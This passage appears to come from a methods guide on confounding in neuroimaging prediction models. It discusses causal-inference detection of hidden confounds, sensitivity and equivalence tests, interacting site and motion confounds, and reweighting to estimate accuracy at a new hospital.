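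Wachinger, Gutierrez Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Confounding Bias in Neuroimaging Datasets with Causal Inference*, tried to detect confounding without measuring the confounds. They used 12,207 scans from 15 datasets. For the healthy people in each dataset, they compared two explanations of the volume of a brain structure:

- **Causal:** age and sex influence the volume, as in an ordinary linear regression.
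- **Confounded:** a single hidden variable influences age, sex and the volume, which are otherwise unrelated.

The method assumes that the true explanation is the one that describes the data most briefly. It calculates a description length, L, for each, which is shorter when the explanation fits well without fine-tuning, and takes the difference:

Δ = L(confounded) − L(causal)

A positive Δ favours the causal explanation. Averaged over 22 brain structures, Δ was highest in the Human Connectome Project, which used one customised scanner, and was zero or negative in five datasets. In a large Alzheimer's study, the fluid-filled ventricles, which expand with age, looked most causal, and the cortex of the cerebellum looked most confounded.

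These results are plausible, but the explanation for the five datasets is doubtful. Wachinger and colleagues suggest the reason is that the scans came from various sites and scanners, but one of the five datasets had a single site, two had only two sites, and a dataset with 32 sites looked causal. The five also had the fewest healthy people, roughly 70 to 190 each, and Δ tends to be closer to zero in small samples. The method also assumes linear relationships and one hidden variable, and the researchers warn that other choices could change the conclusions.

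*Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl, 2020) extended the analysis to 35,320 people from 17 datasets. It replaced the original estimation technique, which had proved unstable, and found that most relationships looked confounded. After harmonisation, the results for two datasets switched to causal. But this analysis treated brain volumes as the cause and age as the effect, and a person's brain can't change their age, so a positive Δ can't be evidence of causation in the ordinary sense. As Wachinger and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the right answer in real data, so the method is better for raising suspicion of confounding than for ruling it out.

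Another approach is to estimate a stand-in for the unmeasured confound and adjust for it. A scanner upgrade, for example, shifts the measurements of many brain regions together, so a statistical model can infer the stand-in from how those measurements vary jointly. Pölsterl and Wachinger (2020), in *Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding*, tested this on partly simulated data with known effects. In one setting, adjusting for age alone reduced the error from 20.1 to 19.4, and adding the stand-in reduced it to 17.4, about as low as adjusting for the real confounds (17.9). The method requires the confound to affect several regions, so it would miss the dental artefact. It could also remove the effects of real disease that affects the whole brain.

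Sensitivity analysis doesn't try to find the hidden confound. It calculates how strong one would have to be. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, and *Robust Mendelian randomization in the presence of residual population stratification* gives a formula. Without its allowance for statistical significance, the formula is:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f² = r² / (1 − r²)

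Here r is the partial correlation of prediction and target. For r = 0.34, the robustness value is 0.30, so a hidden confound that explained less than 30% of the remaining variance in both the predictions and the target couldn't account for the result. But a confound can completely determine a model's output. In the movement example, the error-free part of the confound explains all of the remaining variance in the predictions and only 12% in the target. It is therefore safer to report r², which is 0.12 here.

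The clearest sign of an unmeasured confound is that scans predict something they shouldn't. In the 2019 study, brain volumes and cortical thickness predicted which of the 15 datasets a healthy person came from with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 42.2% from age and sex. A team can run a similar test by predicting whether a volunteer was scanned in the first or second half of the study. This control target is more informative than fish consumption because a scanner upgrade could make earlier and later scans differ. If the scans predict the half among volunteers of similar age and sex, either the scanner or the kind of volunteer changed, and the team should check the service log and recruitment records.

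### Confounds that act together

Checking confounds one at a time can miss a model that relies on nothing else. In the earlier two-site example, 70% of patients and 30% of volunteers had noisy scans at one hospital (A), and the percentages were reversed at the other (B). Suppose a model labels people as patients if their scans are noisy at A or quiet at B:

| Group | Patients labelled as patients | Volunteers labelled as patients |
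|---|---|---|
| All noisy scans | 70% | 30% |
| All quiet scans | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone at hospital A | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone at hospital B | 70% | 30% |
| Noisy at A, or quiet at B | 100% | 100% |
| Quiet at A, or noisy at B | 0% | 0% |

Among people with the same diagnosis, the predictions are unrelated to either noise or hospital, so the model passes the partial test for both. Among people with equally noisy scans, or at the same hospital, patients still get the label more often than volunteers, so the model also passes the full test for both. But the last two rows show that it detects nothing about the illness.

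A sign of this error is that the link between predictions and a confound reverses from one site to another. Rerunning the partial test within each site would reveal the reversal, as would entering the four combinations of noise and hospital as one categorical confound.

Testing every combination of confounds isn't practical. Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues examined 26,674 products of two confounds and kept 84. Most explained very little, but a few explained more than 2% of the variation in at least one brain measurement. A smaller study could test only the combinations of site with noise, movement and head size.

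Dropping confounds because they don't correlate with the target is risky. *Task-induced brain state manipulation improves prediction of individual traits* predicted fluid intelligence from functional connectivity. Movement had no significant correlation with intelligence in 18 of 21 scanning runs, but the predictions often correlated with movement.

It also helps to look at which people the model misclassifies. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* found that people's head movement correlated with how often models misclassified them. Comparing the most frequently misclassified people with everyone else on all the confounds at once can reveal a combination of confounds that nobody thought to test.

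### Small samples and equivalence bounds

A non-significant result from a small sample is weak evidence that a model is free of a confound, as the power figures for the partial confounder test showed. In the Parkinson's study, the predictions correlated at 0.045 with average head movement (p = 0.762), and the paper concludes that movement had no significant confounding effect. Those figures imply a sample of about 47 patients and a 95% confidence interval of −0.25 to 0.33 for the correlation, so the data are compatible with a moderate relationship.

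An equivalence test asks whether the relationship is small enough to ignore:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the largest correlation that wouldn't matter, such as 0.1 in either direction. These limits are the equivalence bounds.
2. Test whether the true correlation is above −0.1.
3. Test whether it is below 0.1.
4. Conclude that the relationship is negligible only if both tests are significant.

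This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies within the bounds. For the Parkinson's model, that interval runs from −0.20 to 0.29, so the model would fail with bounds of ±0.1 or ±0.2. If the true correlation is zero, a study needs about 210 people for an 80% chance of passing with bounds of ±0.2, and about 850 with bounds of ±0.1. To test the predictions among people with the same target value, the researcher can use the partial correlation instead.

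*Custom-molded headcases have limited efficacy in reducing head motion* used this method to compare movement with and without a fitted headcase while people talked in the scanner. After the researchers excluded the images with the most movement, the difference was not significant (p = 0.857). The equivalence test then showed that the difference was small enough to ignore (p < 0.001).

The bounds should depend on how much accuracy the confound could explain. If predictions and target are linked only through a confound, and the relationships are linear, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with the confound. In the Parkinson's study, the upper limits of those two correlations are 0.33 and 0.32, so average movement could produce a correlation of about 0.10 at most. The movement-adjusted model reached 0.835. The paper's conclusion is therefore probably right, although the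 p-value of 0.762 is a poor reason for it.

*A neural signature of sleep deprivation in the human brain* (2026) excluded 20 people, leaving 80, because sleep-deprived people moved more and the groups needed to be comparable. The remaining difference in movement was not significant (p = 0.30), but its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. If movement is roughly normally distributed, a difference of 0.7 would let movement alone classify people with an AUC of about 0.68 to 0.69. The brain model's AUC was 0.90, so average movement is unlikely to explain its performance. When a weaker study reports a p-value without an interval, the difference could still be large enough to explain the model's predictions, and calculating the interval takes a minute.

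### A new hospital

Even thorough checks cover only the hospitals that supplied the data. In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) build this limit into their definition of a confound as a variable that affects the scan and whose association with the target differs between the sample and the population where people will use the model.

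The mixed model from the imaginary sample shows how much this can matter. A clinic might accept it, knowing that it uses movement, because the clinic's patients move too. But a hospital doesn't compare patients with healthy volunteers. It compares them with people who have other complaints, who may move just as much. If the model treats people who moved and people who kept still exactly as before, its accuracy would be:

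| Patients who move | Other people who move | Patients identified | Other people correctly cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% (original sample) | 80% | 81% | 80.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 64% | 45% | 54.5% |

A team can make this table before the new hospital scans anyone for the project, using only the old predictions and an estimate of how often each group moves there. It gives each person in the original test set a weight:

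weight = share with that confound value at the new hospital / share in the original sample

Both shares refer to people with the same diagnosis. In the third row, volunteers who moved get a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If only a few people carry most of the weight, the estimate will be unreliable.

Reweighting can't help when the confound didn't vary in the original data. If one scanner produced every scan, no test on those scans can show whether the model depends on that scanner. The warning sign is a shift in the predictions for healthy people at a new hospital, such as an average predicted brain age five years above their average true age, but the shift might also reflect who volunteered there. *A linked independent component analysis framework for characterizing site-effect patterns* (2026) reports that it couldn't fully separate these explanations because it had no scans of the same people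 at different sites.

Some statistical methods can detect when the data can't settle the question. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which methods based on causal inference sometimes returned "no answer" where conventional methods gave a wrong one.

Scanning the same people on both machines is more direct. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* used such travelling subjects to separate differences between scanners from differences between the people each site recruited. A check of one model can be much smaller. If the difference between a person's two predicted ages has a standard deviation of two years, ten volunteers are enough to estimate the average shift between scanners to within about 1.4 years. That is precise enough to easily detect a five-year shift, but not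 a one-year shift. Including a few patients would also give an early indication of whether the new scanner affects their predictions differently.
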